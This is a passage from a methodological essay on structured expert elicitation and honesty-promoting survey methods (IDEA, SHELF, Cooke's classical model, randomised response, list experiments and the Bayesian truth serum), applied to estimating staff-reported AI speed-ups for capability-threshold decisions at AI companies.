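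The IDEA protocol adds a conversation but keeps the final estimates private. Its name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate, and a company could use it as follows:

1. *Investigate.* Each panel member reads the same evidence, such as the staff survey and output records, and privately answers a four-step question.
2. *Discuss.* The facilitator shows everyone's answers without names. The group talks about why they differ, and checks that everyone has understood the question in the same way.
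3. *Estimate.* Each member privately answers again. Nobody has to agree with anyone.
4. *Aggregate.* The facilitator averages the second set of answers using a rule chosen beforehand.

Suppose six members of a panel put the company's serial labour acceleration at 1.5× and two put it at 4×. The geometric mean is 1.9×. During the discussion, the two realise they were thinking only of how fast they write code. They revise their estimates to 2×, and the mean falls to 1.6×. Several respondents to the Opus 4.6 survey similarly misunderstood the threshold. A discussion with all 16 would have given everyone the chance to correct this misunderstanding, including those who had answered "unlikely" for the wrong reasons.

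*Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and later scored their estimates against what happened. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual members' estimates, and discussion improved both. This is encouraging for questions whose answers will be known within months, though none of the participants' employers had as much at stake as an AI company does.

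The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is designed to produce a single probability distribution that the experts agree on. The facilitator first trains the experts in probability and gives them a dossier of evidence. Each expert privately writes down limits, a median and usually quartiles (values with a quarter of the probability below or above them). The facilitator displays a curve for each expert, and the group discusses the differences. The experts then try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator fits a curve to the agreed figures and tests it with the group, for example by asking whether they accept the 10% chance it implies of a multiplier above 3×.

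Asking about an impartial observer lets people compromise without giving up their own opinions. SHELF also produces a careful written record of the reasons. There is less evidence on its accuracy than on Delphi's, partly because SHELF groups usually work on a few quantities whose true values stay unknown for years.

For an AI company, IDEA looks like the better choice. In a SHELF meeting, an engineer may have to argue about a number that affects a launch in front of the executive who wants the launch, and silence can look like agreement. IDEA includes the same discussion but lets the engineer disagree in private afterwards. Both methods need an independent facilitator and perhaps two or three hours from each participant, which is a modest amount of time for a decision about a capability threshold.

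### Sampling error

Anthropic did not publish the individual answers to the Opus 4.6 poll, but the sampling error can be roughly calculated from their range. The lowest multiplier was 1.3× and the highest 8×, a difference of 1.82 in natural logarithms. In a sample of 16 from a bell curve, the highest and lowest values are typically about 3.5 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation of the logarithms is about 1.82 ÷ 3.5, or roughly 0.5.

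If *s* is that standard deviation and *n* the number of respondents, a 95% interval for the geometric mean *G* runs from *G* ÷ *k* to *G* × *k*, where

*k* = *e*^(*t* × *s* / √*n*)

and *t* is about 2 (2.13 for 16 people and 1.98 for 130).

| Respondents | *k* | Interval around the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.31 | 23% below to 31% above |
| 130 | 1.09 | 8% below to 9% above |

If the geometric mean for Opus 4.6 was close to the median of 2×, the interval runs from about 1.5× to 2.6×. For the 4× reported for Mythos Preview, it runs from about 3.7× to 4.4× if those answers had a similar spread. Narrowing the interval to 5% either way would take about 400 respondents. These figures assume a random sample, which neither poll had, so the intervals are best treated as the minimum uncertainty.

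Small samples are even weaker evidence that nobody believes something. If 15 randomly chosen staff members all answer "no", as many as 18% of the staff could still think the answer is "yes".

Bias shared across respondents could easily be larger than these sampling errors. If the Mythos Preview respondents overstated their gains by a factor of 1.5, as developers did in METR's first trial, their true geometric mean was about 2.7×, far below the interval of 3.7× to 4.4×.

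A surveyor can include this uncertainty in the interval by treating the shared bias as unknown. If the bias has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, a typical survey is off by about a third. The two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, giving a total of 0.33 for 16 respondents and 0.30 for 130. Going from 16 respondents to 130 would narrow the 95% interval only from a factor of 1.9 either way to a factor of 1.8.

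## Weighting respondents by their accuracy on questions with known answers

Some people judge quantities much better than others. A surveyor can measure the difference with seed questions, whose answers the surveyor knows or will soon know, and then give more weight to accurate respondents. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft in the late 1980s. Governments and companies have since used it to study nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

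The model suits a small panel whose members all estimate the same quantity, such as the company's serial labour acceleration, but not a survey in which each engineer reports their own gain. In such a survey, giving an accurate engineer ten times the weight would only pull the result towards that engineer's gain.

### The calibration score

Each panel member gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for about ten seeds, and for the target question as well. The three percentiles divide the possible answers to a seed into four intervals. For a well-calibrated person, the truth should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and the median 45% of the time, between the median and the 95th 45% of the time, and above the 95th 5% of the time. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* sets out how to compare these shares with what happened:

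*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

Here *N* is the number of seeds, *s*ₖ is the share of true answers that fell in interval *k*, *p*ₖ is the expected share (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05), and Σ adds up the four intervals. An empty interval adds zero. *T* is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The calibration score is then

*C* = P(χ² ≥ *T*)

where χ² follows the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. In a spreadsheet, this is CHISQ.DIST.RT(*T*, 3). The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance.

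Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten seeds about how much AI has helped. Ana's counts for the four intervals are 1, 4, 4 and 1:

*T* = 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2) = 0.89, so *C* = 0.83

Ben's counts are 5, 3, 2 and 0. On half the seeds, the truth was lower than a value he had thought it had only a 1-in-20 chance of being below:

*T* = 20 × (0.5 ln 10 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.2 ln 0.444) = 17.3, so *C* = 0.0006

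| Counts in the four intervals | Calibration score | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | Well calibrated |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | Well calibrated, or ranges too wide |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | Bad luck, or ranges slightly too narrow |
| 3, 3, 3, 1 | 0.06 | Ranges probably too narrow |
| 5, 3, 2, 0 | 0.0006 | Estimates much too high |

Ten seeds give only a coarse test. Someone whose ranges are so wide that they always contain the truth still scores 0.55, and the chi-squared distribution is only an approximation with so few seeds. Cooke (2022) accepts in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that ten seeds can reveal only gross differences, but argues that most panels contain them. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) found in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* that only 27% of 530 experts in 49 studies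 scored above 0.05, which supports his argument.

Cooke now calls this score "statistical accuracy", because engineers tend to think that calibrating people means correcting their answers, as one corrects an instrument. The model leaves the answers unchanged and adjusts only how much weight each one gets.

### The information score and the weights

A person can be well calibrated but say little, by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. The information score measures how narrow the ranges are. For each seed, the surveyor finds the smallest interval that contains every member's percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% of its length at each end. The score for that seed is

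*I* = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ)

where *r*ₖ is the share of the extended interval that lies in the member's interval *k*. A member's information score is the average of *I* over all the seeds.

Suppose a seed question asks by what percentage AI cut the average time on a set of tasks, and the answer is 18%. Ana's percentiles are 10%, 16% and 28%, and Ben's are 20%, 24% and 30%. These percentiles and the true answer range from 10% to 30%, so the extended interval runs from 8% to 32%, a length of 24 percentage points. Ana's four intervals cover 2, 6, 12 and 4 of those points, which gives her a score of 0.13. Ben's cover 12, 4, 6 and 2, which gives him a score of 0.57, even though the true answer was outside his range.

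For multipliers, the surveyor should do this on a logarithmic scale. If the extension reaches impossible values, such as a negative percentage of code changes reverted, the surveyor can cut it off at zero, as TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Computing the information score for experts* does in a similar case.

A member's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off *α*:

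*w* = *C* × *Inf* if *C* ≥ *α*, and 0 otherwise

where *Inf* is the member's information score. If Ana's averages 0.4 and Ben's 1.2, Ana's weight is 0.33 and Ben's is 0.0007. Ben's narrow ranges triple his information score, but that barely matters when his calibration score is more than a thousand times lower. This is by design. Information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

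Cooke describes three ways to choose the cut-off. The surveyor can score the combined panel on the seeds as if it were one more member, and pick the cut-off that gives it the highest product of the two scores. This usually leaves only one or two people with weight. The surveyor can also fix the cut-off at 0.05 or 0.01, or set it low enough to keep everyone. For a decision about a capability threshold, a cut-off fixed in advance seems best to me, since a company would struggle to defend a result that rests on one engineer.

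### Combining the distributions

The surveyor combines the members' answers to the target question by averaging their probabilities:

*F*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₑ *F*ₑ(*x*) / Σ *w*ₑ

where *F*ₑ(*x*) is the probability that member *e* gives to the target being *x* or less, and *w*ₑ is that member's weight. The percentiles fix *F*ₑ at three points, and the model spreads the probability evenly between them.

Suppose the target is the company's serial labour acceleration. With the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the results are:

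| | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | Chance that it exceeds 2× |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.2×, 1.6×, 2.5× | 28% |
| Ben | 2×, 3×, 4.5× | 95% |
| Both, with equal weights | 1.2×, 2.2×, 4.3× | 61% |
| Both, with performance weights | 1.2×, 1.6×, 2.5× | 28% |

With equal weights, the panel thinks the figure is probably above 2×. With performance weights and a cut-off of 0.05, Ben drops out and the panel thinks it is probably below 2×. Keeping Ben would hardly change this, because he would have 0.2% of the weight. A real panel would have more members, and the effect would usually be smaller.

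Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call it a common and rather severe mistake to average people's percentiles instead of their probabilities. Averaging percentiles is simpler because it needs no distributions, but if one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, it gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. For Ana and Ben, averaging percentiles on a logarithmic scale would give a range of 1.5× to 3.4×, much narrower than the 1.2× to 4.3× from averaging their probabilities.

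Averaging best guesses has a similar problem. When 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, the average of their medians was 533. The true number was 200, and the medians of the combined distributions were close to it. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) argues that a few extreme guesses can dominate such an average so much that adding experts makes it less accurate.

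### Seeds for an AI laboratory

Researchers who elicit judgements about AI risk have so far used lighter checks than this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes giving experts simple calibration exercises before they answer, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists calibration against known answers as an unresolved challenge. The seed questions in this table are therefore untested proposals.

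| Seed | Example | Resemblance to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned tasks | In last month's trial, how many times as long did tasks take without AI as with it? | Close: measures AI's effect against work without AI |
| New model against old | How many times as long did tasks take with the previous model? | Fairly close, but with a different baseline |
| Rework rate | What percentage of AI-written changes merged in September did someone revert or rewrite within 30 days? | Partial: tests awareness of a hidden cost |
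| Logged task times | What was the median time to repair a failed training run last quarter? | Weak: tests knowledge of the work, not of AI's effect |
| Merged changes | By what factor did merged changes per engineer rise between spring and autumn? | Weak: tests knowledge of output, whatever the cause |
| Public facts about AI | What did a newly released model score on a given benchmark? | None: tests general knowledge and care with ranges |

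It matters that seed questions resemble the survey's questions about AI speed-up, because people can be accurate about their work and wrong about AI. The developers in METR's first trial and the participants in Yu and colleagues' study were much better at predicting task times than at judging how much AI helped. Seed questions about unaided task times could have given both groups good scores, which would have increased the weight on their wrong answers about AI.

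The best seed questions are also the hardest to get, since many developers now refuse to work without AI. One trial can supply several if the surveyor asks separately about debugging, data analysis and new experiments. Small trials give noisy results, so the surveyor should ask what figure the trial reported rather than what AI's true effect was. The surveyor then has a definite answer to score against, and respondents can widen their ranges to allow for the noise.

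Respondents must not be able to look up the answers. At a company with internal dashboards, the surveyor may need to ask about figures the company has not yet released, or about the coming month.

The formula for *C* assumes that the seeds are independent, but seeds from a single log may not be. If an outage slowed everyone down in September, ten questions about September could all have unexpectedly low answers, and a well-calibrated person might look badly calibrated because of that one surprise. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined three social-science studies whose seeds shared regions, periods or types of quantity, and estimated that their 18 to 21 seeds were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more seeds of the same kind helps only up to a point. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even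 a very large set is equivalent to no more than about 15 independent seeds.

A simple correction is to replace *N* in the formula for *T* with the number of independent seeds that would carry as much information as the actual ones. If Ana's and Ben's ten seeds carried as much information as six independent ones, her calibration score would rise from 0.83 to 0.91 and his from 0.0006 to 0.015. Ben would still fall below a cut-off of 0.05, but Ana's score would be about 60 times his instead of nearly 1,400 times. Calleo warns that conclusions about individual experts depend on how one models the dependence, so taking seeds from several sources and months is safer than relying on the correction.

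### Whether the weights help on new questions

Performance weights nearly always look good on the seed questions used to calculate them, but they are useful only if the people who did well on those seeds also do better on other questions. Researchers can rarely check this on the target questions, whose answers usually stay unknown, so they set some seeds aside, calculate the weights from the rest, and test the combined distribution on those set aside.

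In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested whether weighting respondents by their accuracy gives better predictions than weighting them equally. He removed one question with a known answer at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Accuracy weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be chance.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Removing a seed erases the credit for answering it well and the penalty for answering it badly, so the weights shift towards the people who will predict it worst. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and the other 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails,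 both experts have predicted the tosses equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined probability of tails is 50%. If one tail is removed, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined probability of the missing tail falls to 32%. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined probability of heads to 32%.

Cooke instead split the seeds of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance*, tried every possible split of the seeds in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45 of those studies. Across 75 million predictions, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one 74% of the time. Colson and Cooke calculated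 weights from 80% of the seeds in 33 newer studies, and performance weights did better in 26. When Cooke and colleagues extended this set to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42.

These results address Clemen's doubt fairly well, but the tests of whole studies define a "win" as a higher product of calibration and information, the same quantity that determines the weights. On calibration alone, equal weights did better on the seeds set aside, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 in the 49 studies. Performance weights won because their distributions were much more informative, with ranges very roughly half as wide. That is a good trade for many decisions, but for a capability threshold, a narrow range that misses the truth is probably worse than a wide one that contains it. I would therefore publish both the equal-weighted and performance-weighted results and treat a large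 difference between them as a warning.

Cooke devised the method and co-wrote much of the evidence for it, and independent tests have had less consistent results. Lin and Cheng, who also removed one seed question at a time, found a significant advantage when they analysed 28 studies but not when they analysed 40. Colson and Cooke report large discrepancies between those calculations and the results from the standard software.

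The benefit also varies greatly between panels. In the 33 studies, the product of the two scores with accuracy weighting ranged from 0.44 times that with equal weights, in a study of surgical procedures, to 7.5 times, in a study of errors by flight crews. The benefit depended most on whether the panel contained at least one very well-calibrated person. Among the 49 studies, the typical ratio was 2.1 where the best member's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 where it was lower. Weighting a laboratory's panel will therefore achieve little if nobody on it does well on the seed questions.

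Cooke and colleagues also tested whether luck alone could explain the differences between experts. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which removes any lasting difference in skill. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could still account for the differences in about a fifth of panels.

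A laboratory that can't find good seeds can still get much of the benefit by asking experts for ranges and combining them into an equally weighted distribution, which accounted for most of the improvement in the same data. Averaging experts' medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of that distribution, and 1.65 times as large as using performance weights. The performance weights seem to have been tested on the same seeds used to set them, so their true advantage over equal weights may be smaller.

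Weighting can't remove an overestimate that the whole panel shares, but the seed questions would at least reveal it, because everyone would have counts like Ben's.

### Accurate respondents with a stake

A good score on the seed questions shows that someone can judge such quantities and was willing to answer honestly when the surveyor could check. The target question has no known answer, so a false answer to it does not lower their score. Ana could believe that the company's multiplier is 3×, report 1.6× because she wants the model released, and keep her calibration score of 0.83.

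Performance weights can give a dishonest respondent more influence. On a panel of ten with equal weights, one dishonest member has a tenth of the influence. If the cut-off leaves only that member and one other, the dishonest member might have half or more. Someone who wants to influence the result therefore has a good reason to answer the seed questions carefully and honestly.

The bank analysts described earlier illustrate this concern. Their bias appeared in long-term growth forecasts but not generally in earnings forecasts, so seed questions about earnings would have shown little sign of it.

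Clemen also asked whether the weights reward an honest answer to each individual question, and they do not. The theory behind the cut-off shows only that, over a long series of seeds, people maximise their expected weight by stating probabilities that match their beliefs on average. With ten seeds, someone could get counts like Ana's by giving very wide ranges for eight of them and deliberately absurd ranges for the other two, although the wide ranges would lower their information score.

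Cooke replied that encouraging honest answers and building an accurate combined distribution are different goals. He compared two forecasters who each gave probabilities of rain for 1,000 days, from 5% to 95%. For one, it rained exactly as often as the forecasts implied. For the other, it never rained when the forecast was below 50% and always rained when it was above. A standard score that rewards honesty on each forecast puts the second forecaster ahead, at 0.835 against 0.665, even though those probabilities were badly calibrated. (Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella might agree with that score.)

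A surveyor can make dishonesty harder to hide by choosing a seed question on which respondents have the same stake as on the target question. For example, before a randomised trial of the new model ends, each panel member could predict the measured speed-up. A member who wants a low figure can either lower the prediction and risk being given less weight, or predict honestly and leave a visible gap between the two answers. If someone expects the trial to show 3× but puts the company's serial labour acceleration at 1.2×, the facilitator should ask why. There may be a good reason, such as a shortage of chips that delays experiments however fast people work, and the other members can judge whether it explains so large a gap.

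## Getting honest answers from people with a stake

If an engineer lies when forecasting a trial, the result can expose the lie. Most answers in a staff survey are never checked against a result, so the surveyor has to give staff less reason to misreport.

An engineer might misreport because they fear what a manager will think or because they want to change the survey's result. Anonymity helps only with the fear. Someone who wants the model released can enter a low figure on an anonymous form just as easily, and more safely. To counter the second motive, economists and psychologists have devised payments that, at least in theory, are highest for honest answers.

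### Anonymous forms and outside administrators

On an anonymous form, nobody can connect an answer to a name, while on a confidential one, someone can but promises not to. Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The Impact of Anonymity on Responses to Sensitive Questions*, gave students a chance to cheat and secretly recorded who did. Of those who cheated, 74% admitted it on an anonymous questionnaire, but only 25% did so when the researchers promised confidentiality. An outside body that holds a list of names and gives the company code numbers offers confidentiality, the weaker protection.

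Anonymity can also make people careless. *Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports* (Lelkes et al., 2012) reports three studies with students in which anonymous respondents sometimes admitted more but consistently answered less accurately. This matters for a speed-up multiplier, which takes some effort to estimate. A surveyor could ask for names on the questions about tasks and hours, and put the one or two questions that bear on a capability threshold on a separate anonymous form.

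An outside organisation can collect the forms so that the company never holds them. This helps only if staff trust the organisation more than their employer and it can refuse the employer's requests for more detail. Nobody appears to have tested whether staff at AI companies answer an outsider differently. Outsiders can also have biases, as METR suspects its staff did in its survey of technical workers.

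### Randomised response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965. Each respondent privately draws one of two opposite statements and says only whether it is true. Suppose 70% of the cards read "I have overstated my gain from AI in a company survey" and 30% read "I have never overstated my gain from AI in a company survey". The surveyor doesn't know which card anyone drew, but knows the proportions. If *p* is the share of cards with the first statement and *λ* the share of respondents who answer "true", the share who have overstated their gain is

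*π* = (*λ* − 1 + *p*) / (2*p* − 1)

If 42% answer "true", *π* is (0.42 − 0.30) ÷ 0.40, or 30%. A manager who saw that an engineer had answered "true" could raise their suspicion only from 30% to 50%.

The method depends on people understanding this protection and following the instructions. Engineers may reasonably distrust a random draw made by company software, so a pack of cards is better.

*An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) tested randomised response against the official results of a 2011 Mississippi abortion referendum. Direct questions considerably understated the vote against the measure, and randomised response came closest to the true figure. But *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments showing that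 the method can produce lower estimates than direct questions, and sometimes negative ones. Respondents worried that an innocent answer would look like an admission, so they gave the safe answer even when the instructions required the other one.

### List experiments

In a list experiment, respondents report how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. A random half see four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work" and "I have worked here for more than two years". The other half see the same four plus "I have overstated my gain from AI in a company survey". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, the difference of 0.3 means about 30% have overstated their gain.

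The method works if the extra statement doesn't change how people count the others, and if they count honestly. Someone for whom all five statements are true loses the protection, because answering "five" reveals that the extra statement is true. The harmless statements should therefore be chosen so that they are rarely all true of the same person.

The harmless statements also add a lot of noise. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the 95% margin of error is

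1.96 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.28

The estimate of 30% therefore comes with a range of 2% to 58%. The table compares the methods when the true share is 30%.

| Method | Margin with 16 people | Margin with 200 people | People needed for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, answered honestly | 22 points | 6 points | About 80 |
| Randomised response, with 70% of cards carrying the first statement | 60 points | 17 points | About 590 |
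| List experiment | 98 points | 28 points | About 1,540 |

A useful list experiment would need more than 11 times as many people as Anthropic's 2025 survey of 132 staff. It would also show only how many people overstate their gains, not by how much.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that direct questions were typically biased by less than 10 percentage points. In a small organisation, a list experiment's random error could easily be larger than the bias it removes.

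### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays people according to how well their answers predict a colleague's answers. It works better for questions about something several people have seen, such as a shared project, than for questions about each person's own speed-up.

Suppose a surveyor asks a team whether AI more than halved the time a project took. Someone who saw a large saving thinks a randomly chosen teammate is 60% likely to answer "yes", while someone who didn't puts the chance at 20%. The surveyor knows this, and treats each "yes" as a 60% forecast and each "no" as a 20% forecast. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the teammate's actual answer. (The surveyor can add a fixed sum so that nobody owes money.)

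If the teammates are honest, a person who saw a large saving expects a score of 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or −0.67, for answering "yes". For a false "no", they expect 0.6 ln 0.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or −1.05, so honesty scores higher. But if the whole team agrees to answer "no", everyone scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, which is better than anyone can expect when the whole team is honest. A team that wants a low figure would therefore be paid extra for colluding.

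*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such schemes and describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers playing a simple version soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. A comparison group on flat pay was more truthful. The game made collusion easy, since people played many rounds, and honest answers took no effort. A one-off survey would be harder to rig, but colleagues who share an office can talk beforehand.

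In reciprocal scoring, a promising variation, respondents earn more the closer they come to another group's estimate. Karger and colleagues tested a version with 1,284 people. Those paid for matching skilled forecasters' predictions were more accurate than those on flat pay, and about as accurate as those paid according to real outcomes. An AI company could pay a staff panel for matching the estimate of an outside panel that had seen the same records. The outsiders would have less reason to distort their estimates, so staff would gain little by colluding with each other. However, Lehmann warns that experts may hold back private information if they doubt that the other group has it. That information is the main reason to survey staff.

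### Prelec's truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at MIT, published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what percentage of respondents will choose each option. An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents predicted.

Suppose 40% of staff answer that AI multiplies the value of their work by more than 2×, while respondents predicted on average that 25% would. "Above 2×" earns ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. The other answer, which 60% gave and respondents predicted 75% would, earns ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. The full score adds a second part for predicting colleagues' answers well:

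score = ln(*s*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + *α* × Σ *s*ⱼ ln(*q*ⱼ / *s*ⱼ)

Here *k* is the respondent's own answer, *s* is the share of people who gave an answer, *g* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it, and *q* is the respondent's own prediction. The sum covers all the possible answers, and *α* sets how much predictions count. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. With *α* at 1:

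| Answer | Predicted share for "above 2×" | Score for answer | Score for prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2× | 40% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Above 2× | 25% | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| 2× or below | 25% | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| 2× or below | 10% | −0.22 | −0.31 | −0.53 |

Engineers can expect honest answers to score well because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. Suppose engineers with large gains expect 45% of colleagues to answer "above 2×", and engineers with small gains expect 20%. An engineer with a large gain who knows about this difference will expect the average prediction to be about 29%, which is below their own 45%. They therefore expect "above 2×" to be more common than predicted, and so to score well. An engineer with a small gain expects the same of "2× or below".

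Prelec proved that honest answers maximise the expected score if everyone else is honest, the sample is large, and people start from the same beliefs and update them in the same way. Real respondents don't meet these conditions exactly. The method also needs a fixed set of answers, so a surveyor would have to divide speed-up multipliers into ranges. The scores for neighbouring ranges can make no sense. Lehmann describes a study of energy forecasts in which experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, scored well, but those who predicted 26% to 50% scored below zero.

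### Evidence on the truth serum

Weaver and Prelec (2013) report the most encouraging test in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, without telling them that 24 were made up. Some participants could win a $25 bonus for a high truth-serum score, and some earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

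| Payment | Real items recognised | Invented items "recognised" |
|---|---|---|
| Random chance of a bonus | 58% | 20% |
| The same, plus ten cents per claim | 71% | 42% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% |
| Truth serum, plus ten cents per claim | 57% | 14% |

The truth serum cancelled out the payment for exaggerating, but the researchers had deliberately made the expected bonus for honesty (about $8.33) larger than the extra payments for false claims (at most $4.17). An engineer who fears a poor performance review has more than $4 at stake, so a company would need to make the survey anonymous for a modest bonus to have much effect.

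Participants in this experiment were told that honesty would be rewarded, but not how the formula worked. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that most tests of the truth serum test the announcement rather than the formula. He finds that the announcement improves accuracy slightly but fairly reliably. It can also mislead, since honesty maximises the payment only if other people are honest too, and staff at an AI company could look up the formula and work that out. There is some evidence for the formula itself. In a later experiment, Weaver and Prelec paid 27 people by the truth serum without explaining it, and they made fewer false claims as they saw what each answer earned.

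The best-known use of the truth serum on professionals is John, Loewenstein and Prelec's 2012 survey of questionable research practices, which more than 2,000 American psychologists answered. The researchers told a random group that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, and told the others that the donation was fixed. In the truth-serum group, 35% admitted presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, against 27% of the others. For falsifying data, the figures were 1.7% and 0.6%. The truth-serum group admitted more on nine of the ten practices, but only two of the differences were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

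The survey also asked what share of the psychologists who had used each practice would admit it. Lehmann objects that this question assumes some respondents will lie, whereas the truth serum is guaranteed to reward honesty only when everyone else is honest. Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, criticise the survey for not separating people who had ever used a practice from those who used it often. They asked German psychologists about both, and their estimates of how common the practices were were orders of magnitude lower. A staff survey has the same problem, because an engineer who once rounded 1.8× up to 2× and one who doubles every answer would both admit to overstating their gains.

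Two later tests were registered reports, for which researchers commit to their methods and analysis before collecting data. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen found no significant difference between people on flat pay and people who answered under the truth serum. They also found weak evidence that merely predicting other people's answers changes a respondent's own. Adding the prediction question to a survey may therefore shift the answers without making them more honest.

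In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people whether they agreed with socially undesirable statements, such as that some groups are inferior to others. They expected the truth serum to draw out more agreement, but the two truth-serum groups agreed less, averaging about 23 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 25 for the group on ordinary pay. Participants may have tried harder to please researchers who were scoring their honesty, or the researchers may have misjudged which answers were undesirable. If the first explanation is right, the truth serum could make staff more likely to give the answer they think their employer wants.

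Given this record, an AI company should not rely on the truth serum for a threshold decision. Lehmann likewise concludes that nobody can yet recommend such schemes for policy or business.

Choice-matching is easier to explain. Respondents answer the question that can't be checked and another that can, such as what speed-up a forthcoming trial will measure. Their payment depends partly on how accurately they answer the second question, and partly on how accurately it was answered by everyone who gave the same answer as them to the first. An engineer who lies on the first question is grouped with people they expect to forecast badly, so they expect a lower payment.

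This requires respondents to believe that the two answers are correlated. In a Warsaw study that paired willingness to pay for solar panels with spending on reforestation, only 54% of people thought the two rose together, and up to 25% thought one rose as the other fell. A trial of AI's speed-up is more closely related to the company's multiplier than reforestation is to solar panels, but a chip shortage could still make honest answers to the two questions diverge.

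### Sincere mistakes

These methods address dishonesty but don't correct sincere errors. The developers in METR's first trial mistakenly believed that AI had sped them up. An anonymous form, a pack of cards or a bonus for honesty would have led them to report that belief more faithfully.

The payment schemes can reward a mistake that colleagues share. Suppose the company's true multiplier is 1.5×, but 70% of staff sincerely believe it is above 2×, and people predicted on average that 60% would say so. Under the truth serum, the wrong answer earns ln(0.70/0.60), or 0.15, and the right one earns ln(0.30/0.40), or −0.29. Similarly, in one of Weaver and Prelec's truth-serum groups, 54% of people claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", presumably because they confused it with "interjection".

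Exaggeration can also score well if everyone does it. When Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the people they had paid only to exaggerate, saying they recognised an invented item scored 0.23 on average, and saying they did not scored 0.08.

The 30% who are right can still score well if they know that most colleagues disagree with them, because they will then predict a low share for their own answer. If they expect only 20% of staff to agree with them, and the mistaken majority expects 10% to hold the minority view, the average prediction is about 12% and the right answer earns ln(0.30/0.12), or about 0.9. Prelec and colleagues have used this pattern to identify the correct answer when most people are wrong. Lehmann reports that the method beat majority voting in their studies but did not do significantly better in a later one. Staff who have seen the results of a productivity trial might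 form such a minority, but staff who share an unusual mistake might produce the same pattern.

### Small teams and control over publication

Small teams make it hard to hide who gave which answer. Suppose a company receives a geometric mean of 2× for a team of six and, in a separate breakdown, 1.7× for the five who are not senior scientists. Anyone can then calculate the sixth person's answer as 2⁶ ÷ 1.7⁵, or about 4.5×. Withholding results for groups of fewer than five would not prevent this, because both groups have at least five people. The administrator has to check every combination of published figures, or publish only one breakdown.

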